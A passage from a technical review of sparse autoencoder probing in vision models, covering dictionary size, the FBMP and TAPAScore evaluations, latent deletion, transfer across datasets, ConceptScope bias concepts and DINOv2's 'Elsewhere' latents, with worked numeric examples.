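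Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a large dictionary can inflate probing scores by itself because, whatever the concept, some of its latents will correlate with it. They used one dictionary size per model, so their probing results don't isolate the effect of size.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the underlying features either. A separate test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, in 100 dimensions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each latent) and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. TopK recovered 43% of the features.

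All these probing numbers, including the 0.669 and 0.721, are for language, so they can't be assumed to hold for CLIP. The researchers compared trained SAEs on CLIP with randomly initialised ones only by looking at the images that activated rarely active latents. Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

### Counting latents that match a hierarchy

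There is a numerical comparison with random vectors for DINOv2, though it doesn't use probes. ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy in which killer whales are whales and whales are animals. Olson and colleagues listed the classes that activate each feature and found the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. The feature's ontological coverage is

coverage = (classes that activate the feature) / (ImageNet classes in that category).

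A latent that responds to three of the four classes in a category has a coverage of 0.75. If it also responds to teapots, the smallest category that contains every class it responds to may include nearly all 1,000 classes, which would lower its coverage to about 0.004.

| Features from all 40 layers | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |
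| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Original units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

The SAE had eight times as many candidates as the original model, but this doesn't explain the difference. If the original units had passed the higher threshold at the SAE's rate, about 60 would have passed, but none did. At the random vectors' rate, we would expect about one, so the original units look no better than random on this measure.

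The main caveat is that any latent responding to only one class automatically has a coverage of 1. A latent for killer whales alone would count, although it gives no evidence about the hierarchy. Olson and colleagues note this limitation and report that layer 36 has 90 latents with full coverage of more than one class, for groups such as whales, woodwind instruments and warships. Those 90 are better evidence for broad concepts than the total of 479, but they make up less than 1% of the layer's 12,288 latents.

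### Matching groups of latents to labels

Klotz and colleagues combined an untrained baseline with a search for groups of latents. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, using two labelled datasets. CUB has photographs of birds with 312 attributes, such as "striped breast", and COCO has labels for 80 kinds of object. They treated each latent as simply on or off, and called their search Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, or FBMP. For each attribute, it works as follows:

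1. Start with the list of images that have the attribute. These are the images still to explain.
2. Find the latent whose active images best match that list.
3. Combine it with the latents already chosen, so that the group is on whenever at least one of them is on.
4. If this doesn't improve the group's F1 for the attribute, discard the new latent and stop.
5. Otherwise, remove the images it explains from the list and return to step 2, up to a maximum of three latents by default.

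The researchers recommend F₀.₅ for the match in step 2. With P for precision and R for recall, the general formula is

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

A β below 1 gives precision more weight than recall. This makes sense because later latents can supply missing positives, but a latent's false positives remain once it has joined the group.

For example, suppose 100 images show a striped breast. Latent A fires on all 100 and on 100 others. Latent B fires on 45 of the positives and nothing else. Latent C fires on 50 of the remaining positives and on five of the negatives that A fires on. If step 2 used F1, the search would choose A, which scores 0.67, and then stop because no positives would remain. With F₀.₅, B scores 0.80 and A only 0.56, so the search chooses B and then C. Together they have an F1 of 0.95. Only A covers the last five positives, but adding it would lower F1 to 0.67, so the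 search leaves it out.

FBMP worked much better than taking the latents with the highest individual scores. For a Matryoshka SAE on COCO with a limit of ten latents, FBMP scored 0.34 with a dictionary size of 256 and 0.40 with 2,048. The simpler rule scored 0.08 and 0.16, because it kept adding latents whether or not they helped.

These scores already subtract the result for an untrained SAE of the same size:

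ΔMATCHScore = (average F1 of the trained SAE) − (average F1 of the untrained SAE).

The adjustment is necessary because larger dictionaries get higher matching scores even without training. The untrained score rose steadily between 128 and 4,096 latents for both vision models and both datasets. Subtracting the untrained score removes lucky matches, but it also removes any real information that random directions pick up, so ΔMATCHScore measures what training the SAE adds, not everything the vision model encodes. Logistic regression on the original activations beat every SAE, so the matched latents captured only part of the available information.

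### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match existing labels by responding to a correlated cue rather than the concept itself. Klotz and colleagues therefore used the image-editing model Flux2 to make pairs of images meant to differ in exactly one attribute. For synCUB, they changed one attribute of a bird, such as turning a plain belly into a striped one, while keeping the bird, its pose and its background the same. For synCOCO, they removed every instance of one kind of object from a scene. They chose not to add objects because the results could look unnatural, as with a car in a dining room.

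After filtering, synCUB had 2,933 pairs and synCOCO had 2,534. People checked every remaining synCOCO pair, but only the synCUB pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. In a blind check, reviewers rejected 10.7% of the unflagged synCUB pairs, so about one in ten may contain a faulty edit.

The test uses the groups of latents that FBMP found on the original photographs. When an edit replaces a plain belly with a striped one, the "striped" group should switch on and the "plain" group should switch off. Let δ_add be the change in the group for the added attribute and δ_rem the change in the group for the removed one. Each is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it stays the same. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is

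TAPAScore = (average δ_add) − (average δ_rem).

A perfect score is 2 on synCUB and 1 on synCOCO, where objects only disappear, so scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable. A latent that responds to tennis in general would score zero for "sports ball" if it stayed active after the ball disappeared. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero.

The table shows how the scores changed with dictionary size for SAEs trained on CLIP. Klotz and colleagues plot TAPAScore without listing its values, so the comparison is based on the shape of the curves.

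| Dataset | SAE design | ΔMATCHScore with FBMP | TAPAScore with FBMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | BatchTopK | Highest at 512 latents | Follows the matching score closely |
| CUB | Matryoshka | Highest at 256 | Follows the matching score closely |
| CUB | TopK | Highest at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| CUB | JumpReLU | Highest at 4,096 | Roughly stable |
| COCO | BatchTopK and TopK | Rises, then levels off | Falls after about 512 to 1,024 |
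| COCO | JumpReLU | Levels off around 2,048 | Falls at 4,096 |
| COCO | Matryoshka | Stable or still rising at larger sizes | Highest at 2,048, then level |

The two measures disagree most clearly for the TopK SAEs on CUB. As the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, its groups matched the labels better but responded less correctly when the attribute changed. Across all the COCO configurations, FBMP's matching score had almost no correlation with TAPAScore, and the correlation was negative for single-latent matches. On CUB it was positive. A higher label score therefore doesn't reliably show which SAE responds to the concept itself.

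One possible explanation is that larger dictionaries have latents for particular species. Combining latents for three striped species would match the label "striped breast" fairly well, but their activations might not change when the breast is edited. The researchers did not test this, but they suspect that the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs overfitted on CUB, since larger dictionaries reconstructed test images less accurately. Overfitting can't explain the COCO results, where reconstruction kept improving while TAPAScore fell for most designs.

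The decline is also not universal. For DINOv2, it was mild on COCO and appeared only at the largest sizes, while on CUB Matryoshka's TAPAScore kept improving with size. Recommending moderate dictionaries is reasonable for the CLIP models tested, but it is unclear whether the same sizes would suit other models or datasets. All of these dictionaries also have far fewer than the 12,288 latents that Choi and colleagues used.

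Edits can also affect latents that should stay the same. To check for this, the researchers measured how often the groups for unedited attributes switched on or off, which averaged 0.12 on synCOCO and 0.21 on synCUB. They describe these rates as low, but the synCUB figure means that changing one attribute of a bird affected the groups for about a fifth of the others. Some of these changes may come from imperfect edits or closely related attributes, such as stripes on the breast and on the belly. Changes in opposite directions offset each other in TAPAScore, so random switching could not easily produce a high score.

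### Deleting the latents that a probe relies on

Editing an image tests what makes a latent respond, but researchers can also delete the latent to test how much a classifier depends on it. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trained a linear classifier on all the latents of an SAE to recognise the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. For each class, they set the N latents with the largest weights to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on that class.

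They mainly wanted to find out whether the drop is larger when latents have a single coherent meaning. To score a latent's coherence, they took pairs of images that activate it and compared all the latents active on each image. The score for a pair is the number of latents active on both images divided by the number active on at least one. A latent for bird wings should score high because the images that activate it also share latents for beaks and feathers.

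They trained 18 SAEs for each of three models, DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2, and correlated each SAE's average coherence with its drop in accuracy.

| Latents deleted | DINOv3 | CLIP | BLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 0.87 | 0.16 (not significant) | 0.73 |

Filus and Pokuciński conclude that SAEs with more coherent latents allow more effective deletion. The number of active latents may explain part of this relationship, because SAEs with 10 active latents per image tended to have both higher coherence and larger drops after deletion than those with 32 or 64. When fewer latents are active, each one carries more of the evidence, so deleting one should do more damage whether or not it has a coherent meaning. Comparing SAEs with the same number of active latents would be more convincing. For CLIP, some classifiers also had accuracy as low as 56%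 before any deletion, which may have weakened the correlations for larger N.

The deletion test is still useful because it shows whether the classifier can recognise a class without a given latent, while a one-latent score only shows how well that latent predicts the class by itself. Suppose latents A and B both fire on every zebra and on nothing else. Each is a perfect zebra detector, but a classifier that uses both may still recognise zebras after A is deleted.

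A large drop doesn't prove that A is necessary either, because the classifier's weights were fitted with A present. If the researcher retrained the classifier without A, it could give more weight to B and recover. The full title of *Refit the Probe* (2026) likewise calls deleting a single direction "not a necessity test". Retraining after deletion would show whether the remaining latents contain the same information.

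The deletion also takes place in the SAE's code, after the vision model has run. It shows which latents the added classifier uses, but not whether CLIP or DINOv3 uses them.

### Reasons for a low score

Faulty labels, like feature splitting or a poor basis, can lower a sparse probe's score even when the model encodes the concept. When Klotz and colleagues looked at the images that most activated the latents for "striped breast", they found visible stripes in some birds without that label, so the latents were better than their score suggested. The latents for "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds in general, including several with orange only on their undersides. They really were too broad, but only because the label required a specific body part. Very rare concepts are even harder to capture. None of the top four images for "purple underparts" showed purple underparts, probably because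 CUB has too few examples for the SAE to learn a latent for them.

Finally, the model may encode the concept nonlinearly. Suppose one unit is on when the left half of a photograph is dark, and another when the right half is. The concept "half in shadow" applies when exactly one of them is on. If all four combinations are equally common, no linear probe on these two units can classify more than 75% of the photographs correctly, even though the units together determine the answer. A probe with a hidden layer could classify them all correctly.

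A probe with a hidden layer can also show that linearity is not the problem. In one test in *Refit the Probe*, which studies models trained on tasks such as matching brackets, a linear probe scored 0.560 and a probe with one hidden layer scored 0.525. But when the more flexible probe does better, the gain may come from memorisation, as it could in the ELMo experiments. Hewitt and Liang reduced this risk by cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which lowered accuracy on the control task from 92.8% to 80.6% but accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

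## Do the selected features still work on other image datasets?

A dictionary trained on ImageNet photographs usually contains useful latents for other collections of photographs. There is much less evidence that the latents chosen on one dataset keep working on another, and hardly any that a finished probe with only a few features transfers. Each of these claims needs its own test.

### Three tests, from photographs to sketches

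Suppose a researcher has trained an SAE on photographs, found the latent that best predicts "striped", and set a threshold for it. She now wants to detect stripes in pencil sketches. The three tests differ in how much of her earlier work she reuses.

| Test | Reused from the photographs | Redone with labelled sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary transfer | The SAE's latents | Selection, weights and threshold |
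| Selection transfer | The latents and the choice among them | Weights and threshold |
| Probe transfer | The latents, the choice, the weights and the threshold | Nothing |

In each test, she scores the probe on sketches she did not use to select latents or fit the probe. Each test in the table is stricter than the one above it. A probe that works unchanged should also work after refitting, and a new search could choose the latents that work after refitting, but passing an easier test does not guarantee passing a stricter one.

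Suppose the latent takes values from 4 to 8 on striped photographs and from 0 to 3 on the others, so she sets the probe's threshold at 3.5. Pencil stripes are thinner and paler than a zebra's, and the latent's values on sketches are only a quarter as large, from 1 to 2 with stripes and from 0 to 0.75 without. Every striped sketch still ranks above every unstriped one, so AUROC and AUPRC are both 1. But no sketch reaches 3.5, so the probe finds no stripes and its F1 is 0. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 raises F1 to 1. The latent passes the tests of dictionary transfer and selection transfer but fails the test of probe transfer.

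Sketches can also raise the latent's values. Artists often shade with parallel lines, and if this hatching added 4 to the latent on every sketch, the values would be 8 to 12 with stripes and 4 to 7 without. The ranking would again be perfect, but the probe would classify every sketch as striped. If 10% of the sketches had stripes, its precision would be 10%.

If only some of the unstriped sketches have hatching, the hatched ones may score as high as the striped ones. No threshold can then separate striped from unstriped sketches, so the latent fails selection transfer. Dictionary transfer still succeeds if the dictionary contains another latent that responds to bold stripes and ignores fine hatching.

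Refitting a probe on five latents can move the threshold and also reduce the weight of a latent that has become unreliable. The same five latents may therefore pass selection transfer even if the old probe ranks the sketches badly.

AUROC and AUPRC don't depend on the threshold, so neither is enough to test probe transfer. A fuller report would give F1 at the old threshold, F1 after refitting, and the F1 of a new probe of the same size selected on sketches. An old probe with an F1 of 0.58 has lost very little if the new probe reaches only 0.60, but has failed to transfer well if the new one reaches 0.95.

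### Choosing latents afresh on each dataset

Most of the published scores measure dictionary transfer. Choi and colleagues trained their dictionaries on ImageNet but selected new latents for every category in each of their six datasets. Their results show that an ImageNet dictionary contains latents that help recognise textures and dishes, but not whether the best latent for an object in ImageNet is also the best one for that object in Caltech-256.

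Choi and Lim ran a similar test for ConceptScope, the tool for finding dataset biases. They trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on ImageNet activations from a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. For each concept in six other datasets, they used up to 100 training images per class to find the latent with the highest AUPRC and the threshold with the highest F1. They then scored that latent on the test images.

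For comparison, *Sparse Probing for Transferable Concept Features in Vision Models* had two models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NeXT, write a caption for each image. A language model then judged whether the caption implied the concept. LLaVA-NeXT did better, with an average F1 of 0.58 against 0.43 for BLIP-2.

| Dataset | One latent: AUPRC | One latent: F1 | LLaVA-NeXT captions: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
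| DTD (textures) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| CelebA (facial attributes) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| RAF-DB (emotions) | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Stanford 40 (actions) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

This is good evidence that latents learned from ImageNet are useful elsewhere, since ImageNet has no labels for blond hair or fishing. It is weaker evidence that latents beat captions, because the SAE method used labelled images to choose a latent and a threshold for each concept, while the caption method used none. A caption can also be correct but omit the concept, as when LLaVA-NeXT described irregular shapes and lines in a texture labelled "bubbly".

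Choi and Lim expect this kind of transfer because the SAE is trained without ImageNet's labels, and CLIP already represents many concepts that those labels don't cover. The low scores for textures and emotions fit this explanation if CLIP itself represents those concepts less clearly.

### Following one latent across datasets

A stricter approach is to keep the latent fixed and see what it responds to in other datasets. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, using an SAE called PatchSAE. They mainly studied how CLIP changes when people adapt it to new tasks, but they first checked whether their latents kept the same meaning across datasets.

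PatchSAE is a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. It takes as input the 768 activations output by block 11 of 12 in CLIP ViT-B/16, and it has 49,152 latents, 64 for each activation. About 149 latents are active on a typical token. The researchers trained it on the class and patch tokens of ImageNet photographs, and a latent's values on the patch tokens roughly show where in the image it responds.

Lim and colleagues get one value per image by counting the patches on which a latent exceeds 0.2. This is a third way of pooling, besides the mean and the maximum, and it can cause problems in a transfer test. A latent with the value 0.5 on 20 patches of a photograph gives a count of 20, but if its value is 0.15 on the same patches of a sketch, the count is zero. Refitting the probe's threshold can't recover the signal, because the fixed cutoff removes it before the probe is applied.

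The researchers retrieved the images that most activated two latents from ImageNet and four more specialised datasets, which cover flowers, pets, food and general objects. One latent represented Christmas, and its top images contained Christmas-related objects or styles. The other represented hockey or skating. Its top images from the food dataset included one with a hockey game in the background and another showing a game character on roller skates.

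The hockey latent gave a different result on the flower and pet datasets. Its top images had no clear connection to hockey or skating, but its average activation was also low, as it should be for a good latent when its concept is absent. A search for the top images always returns something, so a researcher who looks only at the pictures might conclude that the latent had changed its meaning. The low activation suggests that these datasets contained little related to its concept.

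Lim and colleagues also compared two images of hens in different styles or settings. The same hen latent was active on the bird in both images, while other latents, such as those for yellow or netting, were active in only one. If this pattern is common, a probe that uses only the hen latent should transfer better than one that also uses latents for the setting.

These examples go further than dictionary transfer because the researchers didn't choose new latents for each dataset. A full selection-transfer test would also need labels and a score. The top few images don't show how many Christmas scenes the latent misses. Agrawal and colleagues raised this objection to visualizations of single units. Lim and colleagues also retrieved images from ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of ImageNet's classes, but again showed examples without measuring accuracy.

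Reusing selected features on a new dataset would be most useful when labels are scarce, because a probe with one latent has few parameters to refit. *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (2023) offers some indirect support. Its method trains a network to use a small set of features shared across tasks, then adapts it to a new domain in 1-shot, 5-shot and 10-shot tests. Averaged over the domains in each benchmark, the method was more accurate than standard training. However, its training explicitly encouraged the network to learn shared features, so the result may not apply to latents taken from an existing model such as CLIP.

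### Moving a whole classifier

Olson and colleagues tested classifiers without refitting them, although these classifiers were not sparse. They took their linear ImageNet classifiers, which read either a model's class token or its SAE code, and tested them on four collections that share ImageNet's labels:

- **ImageNet-V2** has 10,000 new photographs, collected to match the original classes.
- **ImageNet-Sketch** has 50,000 pencil sketches.
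- **ImageNet-A** has 7,500 natural photographs, selected because models get them wrong.
- **ImageNet-R** has 30,000 artistic renditions, such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the original activations first and the SAE code second.

| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 83.23 / 83.84 | 79.67 / 81.85 | 80.14 / 78.28 |
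| ImageNet-V2 | 75.00 / 75.46 | 70.16 / 72.54 | 68.61 / 66.38 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 62.18 / 63.38 | 53.50 / 53.83 | 28.75 / 25.37 |
| ImageNet-A | 58.19 / 61.83 | 42.07 / 39.56 | 5.00 / 2.61 |
| ImageNet-R | 75.15 / 66.31 | 57.54 / 55.77 | 27.34 / 23.21 |

According to the abstract, SAE features "improve out-of-distribution generalization", meaning accuracy on images unlike the training data. The table supports this only in part. The SAE code raised accuracy in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and shifted dataset. The largest gain (3.6 points, on ImageNet-A) and the largest loss (8.8 points, on ImageNet-R) were both for DINOv2. Averaged over the four shifted datasets, the SAE code lowered accuracy for all three models, by 0.9 points for DINOv2, 0.4 for CLIP and 3.0 for the ResNet.

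Some of the gains may also have little to do with the shift. CLIP's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose by 2.2 points with the SAE code, so its 2.4-point gain on ImageNet-V2 is roughly what a generally better classifier would achieve. Only three of the five gains were larger than the same model's gain on the validation images.

Olson and colleagues attribute the ResNet's poor results to its being trained only on ImageNet, which may have taught it features specific to that dataset. This seems plausible, but it doesn't explain why DINOv2 gained 1.2 points on sketches and lost almost nine on artistic renditions. Perhaps an SAE trained on photographs discards information that matters for paintings and sculptures. SAEs trained without the sparsity penalty gave results similar to those from the original activations, which suggests that the penalty, rather than the longer code, causes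 the differences.

For DINOv2, the classifier could use all 12,288 latents for each of the 1,000 classes. A one-latent or five-latent probe might transfer better, because it has fewer chances to pick up cues specific to photographs, or worse, because it has no backup when a latent fails. The classifier also chose the class with the highest score instead of applying a separate threshold to each class. If every latent became half as active on sketches, the same class would often still score highest, but a one-latent probe with a fixed threshold might not detect it.

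The language-model tests by Kantamneni and colleagues are closer to probe transfer with few features, because their SAE probes used only a small share of the latents. These probes often did worse than logistic regression on shifted data. The researchers used only one SAE in this comparison because they couldn't reliably choose among several. Their validation examples came from the original data, and the SAE that did best on those might not have done best on the shifted data. A researcher who moves a stripe probe to sketches has the same problem, because without labelled sketches she can't tell which of her probes will transfer.

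### Why a selected feature fails

A feature can fail on new images because the concept looks different, as stripes do in a pencil sketch, or because the feature was responding to a correlated cue, such as the beach in the sea turtle example.

Waterbirds is a dataset built to study correlated backgrounds, with two classes, waterbirds and landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds in front of a forest or bamboo. In the test set, half of each class appears in front of water and half in front of land.

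Suppose one latent fires on every water background and on nothing else. On the training images, it fires on 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. Another latent responds to the birds themselves and fires on 85% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, for an AUROC of 0.90. A one-feature probe for "waterbird" would use the water latent because it scores higher. On the test images, the water latent's AUROC falls to 0.5, and refitting its weight can't help. The bird latent still scores 0.90, so a new search would find it. Dictionary transfer therefore succeeds even though selection transfer fails. A five-feature probe that includes both latents might pass selection transfer too, since refitting could move the weight from the water latent to the bird latent.

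ConceptScope can help spot such latents before anyone applies the probe to another dataset. It sorts a class's active latents into target concepts, which are needed to recognise the class, and context concepts, which only appear alongside it. Context concepts that are unusually strong in the class count as bias concepts. For a sea turtle, the shell would be a target concept and the beach a bias concept.

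To do this, Choi and Lim take the 20 strongest latents for a class and 128 random training images. They use each latent's patch values to mark a region of the image, then either hide that region or hide everything else. CLIP measures how similar each version is to the name of the class. If sim(x) is the similarity for the full image x, the scores for a latent c are

necessity = average of sim(x) / sim(x without c's region)

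sufficiency = average of sim(c's region only) / sim(x)

alignment = (necessity + sufficiency) / 2.

In one photograph of a freight car, hiding the region of a freight train latent lowered the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20, and keeping only that region raised it to 0.27. This gives a necessity of 1.25, a sufficiency of 1.08 and an alignment of about 1.17. Hiding the railway tracks or the graffiti made almost no difference, and keeping only those regions lowered the similarity. The train is therefore a target concept, and the tracks and graffiti are context.

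A latent counts as a target concept if its alignment score passes a cutoff based on the mean and standard deviation for the class. A context concept counts as a bias if its average activation is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the context concepts. Across ImageNet, Food-101 and SUN397, classes had an average of 2.45 bias concepts, such as french fries for burgers and dog shows for certain breeds. A "burger" probe that used the latent for french fries might do well on Food-101 but badly on images of burgers served alone.

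CLIP has biases that could distort the scores. To check this, Choi and Lim pasted 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. The images' CLIP similarity to "albatross" was higher with the ocean background (0.281) than with the forest (0.252). But the alignment score for the ocean latent was only 0.83 with the ocean background and 0.88 with the forest, while the seabird latent scored 1.05 and 1.15. The method therefore classified the ocean as context despite CLIP's bias. Results from three versions of CLIP, trained on different data, also matched closely on which concepts were targets, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.875, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

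The regions are less reliable. On ADE20K, the patch values had an AUPRC of only 0.40 for marking labelled objects and surfaces, although this beat the attention maps of LLaVA-NeXT (0.30) and BLIP-2 (0.10). The definition of bias also depends only on how strong a concept is within one class. If french fries were just as common in photographs of other dishes, the latent could still count as a bias for burgers, but selecting it would not help a probe identify burgers.

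ConceptScope's main validation comes close to a test of selection transfer. In the version of NICO++ that Choi and Lim used, each of the six classes usually appears with one background in training, such as mammals with rocks. The test set has 50 images of each class with each of six backgrounds. The researchers identified bias latents on the training images, then used the same latents to find the ten test images most likely to show each background. About 73% of these images showed the intended background, compared with 60 to 67% for the best earlier method and about 17% expected from random choices among a class's test images. On Waterbirds, ConceptScope and two earlier methods all reached 100%.

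So latents for backgrounds can keep their meaning when the link between background and class disappears. But the test is fairly lenient, because the training and test images come from the same collection and only the top ten count.

In another experiment, Choi and Lim calculated the average activations of each class's target and bias concepts on ImageNet's training photographs. They then used these averages as thresholds to divide the images in ImageNet-Sketch into four groups, according to whether each concept's activation was above or below its average. More than half of the sketches were above the average for the target concept. The accuracy of 34 image classifiers across the groups also followed the same order as on photographs, from highest when both concepts were strong to lowest when both were weak.

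This suggests that many target latents stay fairly active on sketches, unlike the stripe latent in the example above. The test doesn't measure false positives, because the researchers compared each sketch only with the threshold for its own class. A hippo latent that fired on every sketch would therefore look perfect.

None of these vision studies sets the features, weights and threshold of a one-feature or five-feature probe using photographs and then reports the unchanged probe's precision and recall on sketches.

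### Medical and ecological images

For images that differ greatly from ImageNet, such as medical images, Choi and Lim advise training a new SAE on the target domain or choosing a more suitable vision model. They don't expect even the dictionary to transfer reliably to such images.

A dictionary trained on medical images still has to work across hospitals, which may use different scanners and stains. *EXPOSE* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to build representations of tissue images that are meant to be robust to such domain shifts. To test directly whether the selection transfers, one could choose latents at one hospital, refit their weights at another, and compare the result with that of latents newly selected at the second hospital.

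*TAP-Path* (2026) provides an example of a strict procedure for testing probe transfer, although it tests a whole pruned network instead of a sparse probe. The researchers fixed the model's structure, weights, calibration and thresholds before testing it on 433 images from CPTAC, an outside collection, and used none of those images or labels for tuning. The model did better on one of the collection's two cancers than on the other, so they reported the results separately. *TAP-Path* also warns against comparing accuracy on CPTAC with accuracy on the original data, because the original task had 32 classes and the outside test had only two. The same caution applies to sparse probes when the new dataset has easier negatives.

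Ecological images raise a similar problem to Waterbirds. A camera in a forest photographs every animal against the same trees, so a probe could learn to recognise the location instead of the species. None of the studies above tests a sparse probe on photographs from new field sites. Olson and colleagues used iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, but only to measure how well SAEs trained on ImageNet reconstruct unfamiliar images. An SAE could reconstruct those photographs well even if the latent chosen for a species at one site responded mainly to the trees.

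## Do the selected features still matter for other tasks and after fine-tuning?

Suppose a researcher has found a latent that predicts which photographs show a rabbit, and she now wants to outline the rabbit or estimate its distance. If she keeps the vision model frozen, the latent keeps the same value on every patch, and only the readout (the weights that turn features into an answer) changes. If she fine-tunes the model, the latent's values on the same photographs may change too.

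If the model is frozen, a latent that matters less for a new task still responds to the same things. After fine-tuning, it may matter less because it now responds to different things or because the new readout gives it less weight. A researcher can find out which by running the same photographs through the model before and after fine-tuning and comparing the latent's values.

On a frozen DINOv2, classification, segmentation and depth estimation seem to rely on largely different latents. In a study of CLIP, adaptation mostly kept the existing latents and changed how they map to classes, but the adaptation method it examined does not change CLIP's weights.

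### What three tasks read from the same latents

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2, with about eight active per token. They then took linear probes that read DINOv2's activations directly and calculated how much each latent contributes to the result. If zᵢ is the value of latent i on a patch and dᵢ is its atom, the patch's activation a is roughly the sum of zᵢdᵢ. A probe with weights w therefore computes

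w·a ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ (dᵢ·w),

and the importance of latent i is

(average of zᵢ) × (dᵢ·w).

For example, a latent with an average value of 0.2 and a dot product of 3 with the "rabbit" weights adds 0.6 to the rabbit score on average.

A latent can have a high importance score without helping to tell images apart. Three of the 32,000 latents fire across the whole dataset and encode whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Averaged over an image, they probably add about the same amount to every image's rabbit score.

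Classification used the largest share of the dictionary, followed by segmentation and then depth estimation. This order may reflect the readouts more than DINOv2. As the researchers point out, the classifier probably draws on more latents because it has to separate 1,000 classes, so its weights span more directions.

The paper describes the overlap between the three sets as "often" minimal, based on a two-dimensional map of the dictionary coloured by importance. Counting how many latents the tasks' top-100 lists share would be more informative. Two random lists of 100 from a dictionary of 32,000 would share 0.3 latents on average. If two tasks shared ten, their lists would still be mostly different, but the overlap would be about 30 times what chance predicts.

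The top latents for each task respond to different things. For segmentation, all of the top 50 fire along the edges of objects, such as an animal's ears or the side of a tower. For depth, the researchers altered images in five ways, such as blurring away shadows or warping the perspective, and recorded how the top 100 latents reacted. The three main groups respond to perspective lines, to shadows and gradual changes in lighting, and to sudden changes in fine detail, though many latents respond to more than one of these. A latent chosen because it predicts "rabbit" is therefore unlikely to be among the most useful for finding the rabbit's outline or distance.

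The atoms of the top 100 latents for each task were also more similar to each other than those in random sets of 100. The researchers interpret this as evidence that each task uses its own small region of the activation space. But some of the similarity follows from how they chose the latents. If two atoms each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the same probe weights and are otherwise unrelated, their similarity to each other will average 0.09 instead of zero.

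The new task can also change which tokens a researcher should probe. This version of DINOv2 has four register tokens, extra vectors that, like the class token, don't correspond to any image patch. Hundreds of latents fire only on the registers, while just one fires only on the class token. The register latents that Fel and colleagues inspected respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur. A probe for motion blur that uses only the patch tokens would miss the register latents.

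### Features that fire away from the object

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important latents fires almost everywhere in the image except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They stop firing when the animal is removed from the image, so they aren't simply background detectors.

To test what drives these latents, the researchers covered random parts of a photograph and recorded a latent's activation, running the model 8,000 times for each explanation. For each location, they averaged the activation over the runs in which that location was visible. The average was highest for locations on the animal, even though the latent fires on the patches around it. This is possible because attention passes information between patches, so a patch of grass can carry information about a rabbit on the other side of the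 image.

Suppose a rabbit covers 56 of 256 patches, and its Elsewhere latent is 1 on the other 200. In photographs without a rabbit, the latent is 0 on every patch. Its average over the patches is then 0.78 with a rabbit and 0 without one, so a one-latent probe predicts the image label perfectly. DINOv2's image classifier can use this signal because its input includes the average of the patch vectors along with the class token.

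The same latent is useless for marking the rabbit. It is 0 both on rabbit patches and on every patch of a photograph without a rabbit, so no threshold can separate the two, even with a negative weight.

Unlike an Elsewhere latent, the beach latent in the sea turtle example would still fire without the turtle. A heatmap of where a latent fires doesn't show this difference. ConceptScope would probably classify the rabbit's Elsewhere latent as context, because hiding the region where it fires leaves the rabbit visible. A better test is to cover the animal and check whether the latent stops firing.

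The researchers suggest that DINOv2 has learned a kind of spatial logic, "not the object, but the object exists". A simpler explanation may be that attention spreads information about the rabbit to every patch, but the SAE allows only about eight active latents per token. On the rabbit itself, latents for ears and fur could fill those slots, leaving none for the more general information. The masking results fit both explanations.

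### Why a continuous quantity may need a block

Distance varies continuously, unlike concepts such as "rabbit", which are either present or absent. In principle, a single latent could represent distance with a value that rises steadily from near to far. Whether an SAE learns such a latent depends on how the model arranges distances in its activation space.

Suppose distances from 0 to 10 metres lie along a quarter circle, at the points (cos φ, sin φ), with φ increasing by 9 degrees per metre. Two latents, one for each axis, could represent every point exactly, but most points would activate both. Alternatively, the SAE could have ten atoms along the arc, one for each metre. Every point would then be within 4.5 degrees of an atom, and that atom alone would capture over 99% of the activation's squared length. A tight limit on active latents therefore favours the ten atoms.

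The best single latent would then detect something like "between 3 and 4 metres away", and a probe would need all ten latents to estimate distance over the full range. A researcher might conclude that the model spreads distance over many features, when it uses only two dimensions.

A block avoids this by grouping several latents that switch on or off together. In this example, a block of two could hold both cos φ and sin φ, and the linear formula

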